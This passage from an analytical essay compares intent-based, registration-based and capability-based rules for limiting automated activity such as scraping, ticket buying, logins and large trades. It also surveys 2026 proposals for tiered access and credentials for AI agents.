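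Retributivists hold that punishment is justified only if the offender deserves it. The philosopher Michael Moore describes a proxy crime as using "one morally innocuous act as a proxy for another" act that is wrongful. Retributivists can therefore object that if the parent's act is innocuous, the parent deserves no punishment, however many brokers do the same thing for worse reasons. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan reject proxy crimes outright, and *Proxy Crimes and Overcriminalization* (2022) quotes their position and then questions it. Bystranowski and Mungan also note the worry that such offences can contribute to mass imprisonment.

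Proxy crimes also raise a problem about proof, because they can relax the standard of proof in practice without changing it officially. Prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone owned a hacking program, but they no longer have to prove that the owner meant to hack anybody. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, argues that retributivists have strong reasons to demand a high standard of proof in criminal trials, while people who judge punishment by its consequences may sometimes want to relax it.

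Breaking a cap is often wrong in itself. When a concert has fewer seats than fans and a cap of four tickets each, a person who buys a fifth takes it from somebody who obeyed the cap. A parent has a better excuse than a broker, but both take more than their share by breaking a rule that others obeyed. The senators who supported the FTC made a similar point when they wrote that scalpers "did not play by the rules".

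That reply works only if the resource is scarce and the rule is fair. It doesn't apply to a researcher who exceeds a rate limit while the servers are idle, or to a shop that uses a cap to keep price comparison off its site. It also fails for tools, since owning a network scanner takes nothing from anyone. A ban on owning one has to be justified by its consequences, and the case for it is weak if many owners are honest and the penalty is prison. That is a good reason for the British and German laws to depend on intent, even though this makes them harder to enforce.

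An automatically enforced limit avoids much of the objection because refusing a request isn't punishment. A household that can't buy a fifth ticket may be disappointed, but nobody has accused it of anything. Refusals can still be unfair, but a seller can correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a court can undo a conviction.

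## The three kinds of rule compared on the same cases

A rule against buying tickets to resell would let a parent buy a fifth ticket and forbid a broker to buy any, but nobody could apply it reliably at the checkout. A cap of four tickets can be applied instantly, but it would stop the parent from buying a fifth and let the broker buy four. To compare the kinds of rule fairly, this section applies them all to the same pairs of acts. In each pair, most people would want to allow one act and stop or restrict the other. Assistive software here means a program that helps a disabled person use a computer, for instance by filling in forms from spoken instructions. A hedger trades to offset a risk they already have.

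| Pair | What separates them | Intent-based rule | Registration-based rule | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-comparison agent and a rival's bulk scraper | What happens to the prices afterwards, and usually the number of pages | Can treat them differently, but the shop may never learn the use | Both can register, and the shop may then refuse both | A page limit hardly affects the agent and slows the scraper |
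| Family's ticket-buying agent and a reseller's | Plans to resell, and the number of accounts one buyer controls | Reaches the reseller, usually after the tickets have gone | Helps if it identifies the buyer, not just the agent's developer | Refuses a large family, and stops the reseller only if the seller can count people |
| Assistive software filling in a form and an account thief's script | Whether the account holder agreed | Forbids only the thief, who is hard to find | Burdens disabled people, while thieves can use registered software | A ban on automated input shuts out disabled people, while a limit on attempts slows guessing |
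| Hedger's large order and one meant to move a price | What the order is for | Can separate them, months or years later | Adds little, because the exchange already knows the trader | A size limit restricts both equally |

### Where the rules disagree

A page limit separates the first pair fairly well. An agent comparing kettles for one user opens perhaps a dozen pages, while a rival retailer that wants the whole catalogue has to slow down or spread its requests over many addresses.

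An intent-based rule would have to block the rival for wanting to undercut the shop, which is an odd thing to forbid, since customers benefit from it. The rule would suit a comparison website that serves thousands of people better than the page limit would, because such a website also needs the whole catalogue. Registration would let the shop tell the two companies apart, but a shop that dislikes price comparison would use the names to refuse both. The page limit is probably the best of the three here, because the shop's fairest complaint is about server load, which the page limit restricts directly.

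With tickets, the harm is that one buyer takes seats from others, so the seller has to count people. Registering every buyer would help, but the seller would have to collect proof of identity from every fan. Even then, the cap allows someone to buy four tickets in their own name and plan to sell them all, while a rule against buying to resell forbids it. The seller may not learn of the plan until the tickets appear on a resale site. A seller can reduce this problem by waiting until a few days before the concert to deliver the tickets, which leaves time to examine suspicious orders and put the seats back on sale.

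The login case is easier in one respect, because the account holder, who may not be the visitor, knows whether they asked a program to sign in. They usually want the site to know too. The site can ask them to confirm on their phone, whatever software they use, provided the confirmation works with a screen reader. This fails when a thief tricks the account holder into confirming, but a ban on automated input would be far worse, because it would shut out people who can't type and wouldn't stop a thief who types by hand.

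Limits on login attempts hinder credential stuffing, in which a thief tries long lists of stolen passwords, but they don't stop a thief who has the right password and needs only one attempt. They also make the site worse for everyone else, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) acknowledges.

In the trading case, suppose a pension fund with $500 million of bank shares sells $200 million of index futures because it fears prices will fall. Another trader sells the same amount to push the index down, because it holds options that pay more if the index closes lower. A limit on order size would make both split their orders.

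The better evidence is how each order relates to the trader's other positions. If the index falls, the fund's gain on the futures offsets its loss on the shares, while the other trader gains on both the futures and the options. A regulator that can see every account can therefore infer something about purpose without emails, as SEBI did in the Jane Street case. The inference isn't certain, since a trader who honestly expects a fall might use both futures and options to bet on it.

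Caps on positions also require a judgment about purpose. US law limits how much speculators may hold in some commodity futures but exempts genuine hedging, so whoever applies the cap has to decide whether a position is a hedge or speculation.

### Facts, errors and adaptation

Under an intent-based rule, only the actor knows the intent when the act takes place, so the rule wrongly blocks few permitted uses at that point but lets through many abusive ones. Honest people later face long investigations and paperwork, while abusers can leave less evidence of their intent by writing less down.

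A site can learn who an operator is before the operator acts, either by asking the operator or by checking with whoever keeps the register. Refusing everyone unregistered shuts out some legitimate operators, and trusting everyone registered lets in some abusive ones. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. A model can also run as many copies at once, so a limit per agent does little unless each agent is tied to particular hardware. Counting the people or bank cards behind the agents makes more sense.

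A server can count pages, tickets or login attempts immediately and without anyone's help, but a cap on them burdens honest people who do a lot. Even a very low rate of false refusals can fall on the users a site most needs. In Wikimedia's *API rate limits*, staff of the foundation behind Wikipedia considered a limit of 5,000 requests an hour for logged-in users. It would have affected fewer than 0.1% of them, about 20 people in a given hour, but those people were very active volunteers doing important work.

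Abusers respond to caps by splitting their work or moving it elsewhere. Wikimedia expected that a crackdown on scraping its web pages would drive scrapers to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data.

### Limits beforehand or liability afterwards

Governments face a similar choice over accidents. They can set safety rules beforehand, or leave people free to act and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis that appeared in a law journal the following year, identified four considerations:

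- whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Suppose copying a shop's catalogue would save a rival $5,000 and cost the shop $20,000. A rival certain to pay for the damage wouldn't copy it. If only one copier in ten has to pay, the expected cost is $2,000, and copying is worthwhile. At one in three, the expected cost is about $6,700, which deters a company that can pay in full. A company with only $9,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $3,000 and copying is still worthwhile.

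Large numbers of small automated acts make these problems worse. If 100,000 agents each cost a site one cent, the site loses $1,000 and has nobody worth suing. Account thieves are hard to find, and even after US regulators caught the ticket broker Elite Events, it could pay only a small part of its penalty. Shavell's considerations therefore favour limits that apply beforehand for such acts. For the large order on an exchange, the same considerations favour liability, because trading firms usually have money, regulators can identify them, and they know far better than any regulator why they traded.

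Shavell's analysis fits imperfectly because it dealt with accidents. A factory owner who skimps on safety would still prefer that nobody got hurt, and can't easily multiply factories to get around a limit. A reseller profits from what the rule forbids and responds to a limit by opening more accounts. Shavell also compared liability with regulation by a public authority, whereas on the web the site operator usually sets the limits and may count it as a harm when a customer buys elsewhere for less.

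Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. Regulators know too little about individual risks to set the right level of care, and liability is too weak when people may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. This suggests that a website can set a looser cap if it can sue the few visitors who do serious damage while staying under the cap. Registration can strengthen those lawsuits, since a name makes a defendant easier to find and a bond guarantees some money to pay damages.

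### How often the act occurs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Rules generally take more work to write and standards take more work each time someone applies them, so rules become more attractive as the conduct becomes more frequent.

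Suppose a precise rule costs $200,000 to research and write and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs $20,000 to write but $3,000 each time someone applies it properly. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 60 cases (the $180,000 difference in writing costs divided by $3,000), and a busy online shop makes 60 decisions about whether to admit a visitor every few seconds. A developer can also program an agent to stay below ten requests a second, but would struggle to program it to "use the service reasonably".

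This reasoning strongly favours fixed limits for decisions about individual requests. But frequent acts don't always need a precise rule, because thousands of them may have a single cause. Michael Coscia's 450,000 large orders came from two programs, so one inquiry could cover them all. Even if that inquiry had cost $5 million, that would have been about $11 an order.

A precise rule may also become less accurate once abusers have read it. If a site publishes a limit of ten requests a second, a scraper can send nine from each of many addresses. The site then has to revise the limit, and if it does so every month, writing the rule becomes ongoing work. Keeping the limit secret would make evasion harder, but honest developers couldn't design their agents to comply with it.

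Language models could make standards much cheaper to apply to ordinary traffic. A site might pay a few cents for a model to read the record of a visit and judge whether it was reasonable, instead of paying a lawyer $3,000. But if the record doesn't show whether the buyer plans to resell a ticket, the model will have to guess, just as a lawyer would.

### Using the rules in sequence

These arguments point towards applying the rules in sequence. Everyone gets a modest allowance without giving a name. Those who want more identify themselves and get a higher limit. An actor's intent is investigated only after a suspicious pattern appears, such as forty orders going to one garage.

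Wikimedia has introduced much of this. Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) explains that automated traffic was straining its systems and that about 33% of requests to its APIs were unidentified. In March 2026 Wikimedia listed these limits on requests per hour:

| Client | Limit |
|---|---|
| Identifiable only by IP address | 500 |
| Browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| Bot that logs in | 10,000 |

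The new limits don't apply to accounts that a Wikipedia community has given "bot" rights, or to some clients that the Wikimedia Foundation knows well. Unidentified clients can still read within them, and a volunteer whose bot needs more access can apply for an exemption.

Honest users can have trouble reaching the higher tier. In January 2026 the Wiki Education Dashboard had errors logging users in. A reply in Wikimedia's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026) suggested that the tool wasn't identifying itself as Wikimedia's policy requires. A similar problem affected the services that users of OpenRefine, a data-cleaning program, rely on to match their records with Wikidata. In the forum thread *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a contributor who had corrected the identification still expected errors to continue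 under the new limits. Better error messages would help when a tool identifies itself incorrectly, but a tool that still exceeds the limits after correcting this needs a higher limit or a different host.

Judging intent last can also improve accuracy. The earlier example site has 1,000,000 visits, 1% of them abusive, and its detector flags 9,500 abusive visits and 19,800 legitimate ones. Suppose the site checks all the flagged visits again, with the same error rates but separate evidence, such as delivery addresses. The second check would confirm 9,025 of the abusive visits and wrongly confirm 396 of the legitimate ones, so 96% of the visits the site acted against would be abusive, up from 32%. However, the site would miss another 475 abusive visits.

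The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the detector flags a blind shopper for not using a mouse, and the reviewer treats the same fact as confirmation, the second check adds nothing. Human review of all 29,300 visits at $5 each would cost $146,500, so a site would probably automate most reviews and use people only for cases involving large losses or permanent bans.

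### Tiers proposed for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would build tiers into the web. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that sites should limit agents' request rates by default and block them only for malicious behaviour. Agents would state in each request whom they represent and their purpose, with options such as personal use, research and training. A file called agents.txt would set terms for each group. In the paper's example, personal agents get 100,000 tokens of text a day, subscribers' agents have no limit, and training crawlers need a licence.

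Under the scheme Bandara and colleagues propose, the server would enforce limits according to the purpose an agent declares. A training crawler that declares "personal use" would get the personal allowance, and the proposed cryptographic signature would show who made the declaration but not whether it was true. The scheme would therefore still depend on honest declarations, although Bandara and colleagues say server enforcement distinguishes it from an honour system like robots.txt. It would work better if the daily limit were attached to a user or a paid subscription, which the server can check.

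Xu and Li propose a score from 0 to 100 for a site's confidence that a visitor is an agent. Each operation has its own threshold, so reading a page could require a lower score than posting a review. A visitor that passes a reading test or presents a verified declaration scores 100. Otherwise the score depends on the visitor's behaviour, and the site can ask for a test if the score is too low. The score measures whether a language model is involved, so a reseller with a signed agent would also get 100. The site would need other controls to limit purchases.

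Visitors could also take the test once and then switch to a simple script. If the test used 1,647 tokens and the script then made 1,000 requests, the test would add fewer than two tokens per request. Xu and Li recommend that permission expire and cover a limited number of uses, though they acknowledge that more frequent tests would burden honest agents.

Mozilla (2026) starts from the problem of counting visitors. A rate limit works only if it depends on something that an attacker can't cheaply multiply, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account. Mozilla and others are designing a system called PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, which would let sites use such evidence without learning who the visitor is:

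1. A company that already knows the user, such as a VPN provider they pay, gives their browser a token that vouches for them.
2. When the user visits a new shop, the browser exchanges the token for a credential with a hidden allowance. The shop learns that a company it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not which one.
3. On later visits, the browser proves that the credential is still in good standing. The shop can raise or lower the allowance in response to behaviour, but it can't see the balance or link one visit to another.

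A user's agent could carry the same credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a draft of the underlying design, says the credential alone wouldn't reveal whether the user or the agent was visiting. Someone who relies on assistive software could therefore prove their good standing without disclosing a disability.

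This privacy prevents the shop from knowing who vouched for a visitor, so it has to give everyone the same initial allowance, which in practice means one low enough for the least reliable company on its list. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their own anonymous scheme, which builds on the same design, can't support lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour. The scheme may also make credential stuffing harder to detect. A site using anonymous credentials could still reduce a misbehaving visitor's allowance, but an investigator trying to establish intent would have nobody to question.

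*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, standard registration adds legal protections to encourage people to sign up, and full registration requires a surety bond and an agreed way to resolve disputes. The identifier addresses Shavell's worry about people who escape lawsuits, and the bond addresses his worry about people who can't pay. But the scheme responds only after an agent has departed from its registered function, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes, so a ticket seller would still want a cap.

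Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. People buying for themselves would face no new checks. Businesses would therefore still have to tell agents from people, and an agent in its user's browser can pass as the user. A shop that risked penalties for serving unregistered agents would need very good detection or would have to start asking everyone for identification.

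Other proposals concern the user's control over the agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a US bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require agents to get limited, revocable permission from their users and to keep records of their actions. Those records could help show whether a user had asked for one ticket or forty. AI Frontiers (2026) combines identifiers for agents with limits on what they can do in financial systems, so that a rogue agent can't amass large sums.

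### Whether the combination gathers every fault

Combining three flawed rules in tiers may be worse than using one. For example, the cap would slow down a researcher testing whether a shop charges some customers more. Registering for a higher limit would alert the shop, and her unusual pattern of visits may prompt an investigation. She would be better off under a simple cap. A tiered scheme can reduce the harm by letting her register with somebody other than the shop and by not treating anonymity as suspicious in itself, but it can't give her unlimited access without offering the same to a scraper.

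Most people would never encounter all three faults, because they would stay within the basic allowance. The objection is stronger when applied to abusers, who can choose the easiest route. Under Wikimedia's limits, a scraper with 1,000 IP addresses could make 500,000 requests an hour without identifying itself, fifty times the limit for a bot that logs in. Unless a site can recognise that those addresses belong together, it allows a dishonest bot more requests than an honest one.

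Some services have begun to address this. Crossref sets different limits for different types of request, and expects this to affect only a few users, who send large numbers of complex requests from several IP addresses (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). In July 2026, Spotify raised the number of apps a developer could create from 1 to 25 and made apps in development share one quota per developer account (*Web API Changelog*, 2026). With a separate quota for each app, a developer could have multiplied their allowance by 25. A developer with several accounts could still get more, so Spotify also has to make extra accounts hard to create.

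The sequence suits some of the four pairs better than others. It works well for price comparison, where a cap protects the server and a company that needs the whole catalogue can ask for a higher limit. For tickets, it depends on how well the seller can count buyers, and the seller has to hold back the tickets long enough to act on any investigation. It works poorly for logins, because a thief with a stolen password can stay within the basic allowance and do all the harm in one visit. The site has to check with the account holder before granting access, however few requests the visitor makes.

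In the trading case, regulators have to rely almost entirely on the inquiry into intent, because both large orders pass the size check and both traders are identified. They have to compare each order with the trader's other positions and ask for an explanation. Caps and registration can still prevent accidental orders and preserve the records. If regulators treated every large order as suspicious, the pension fund would have to justify its hedge each time, and a manipulator would learn to trade in smaller amounts.
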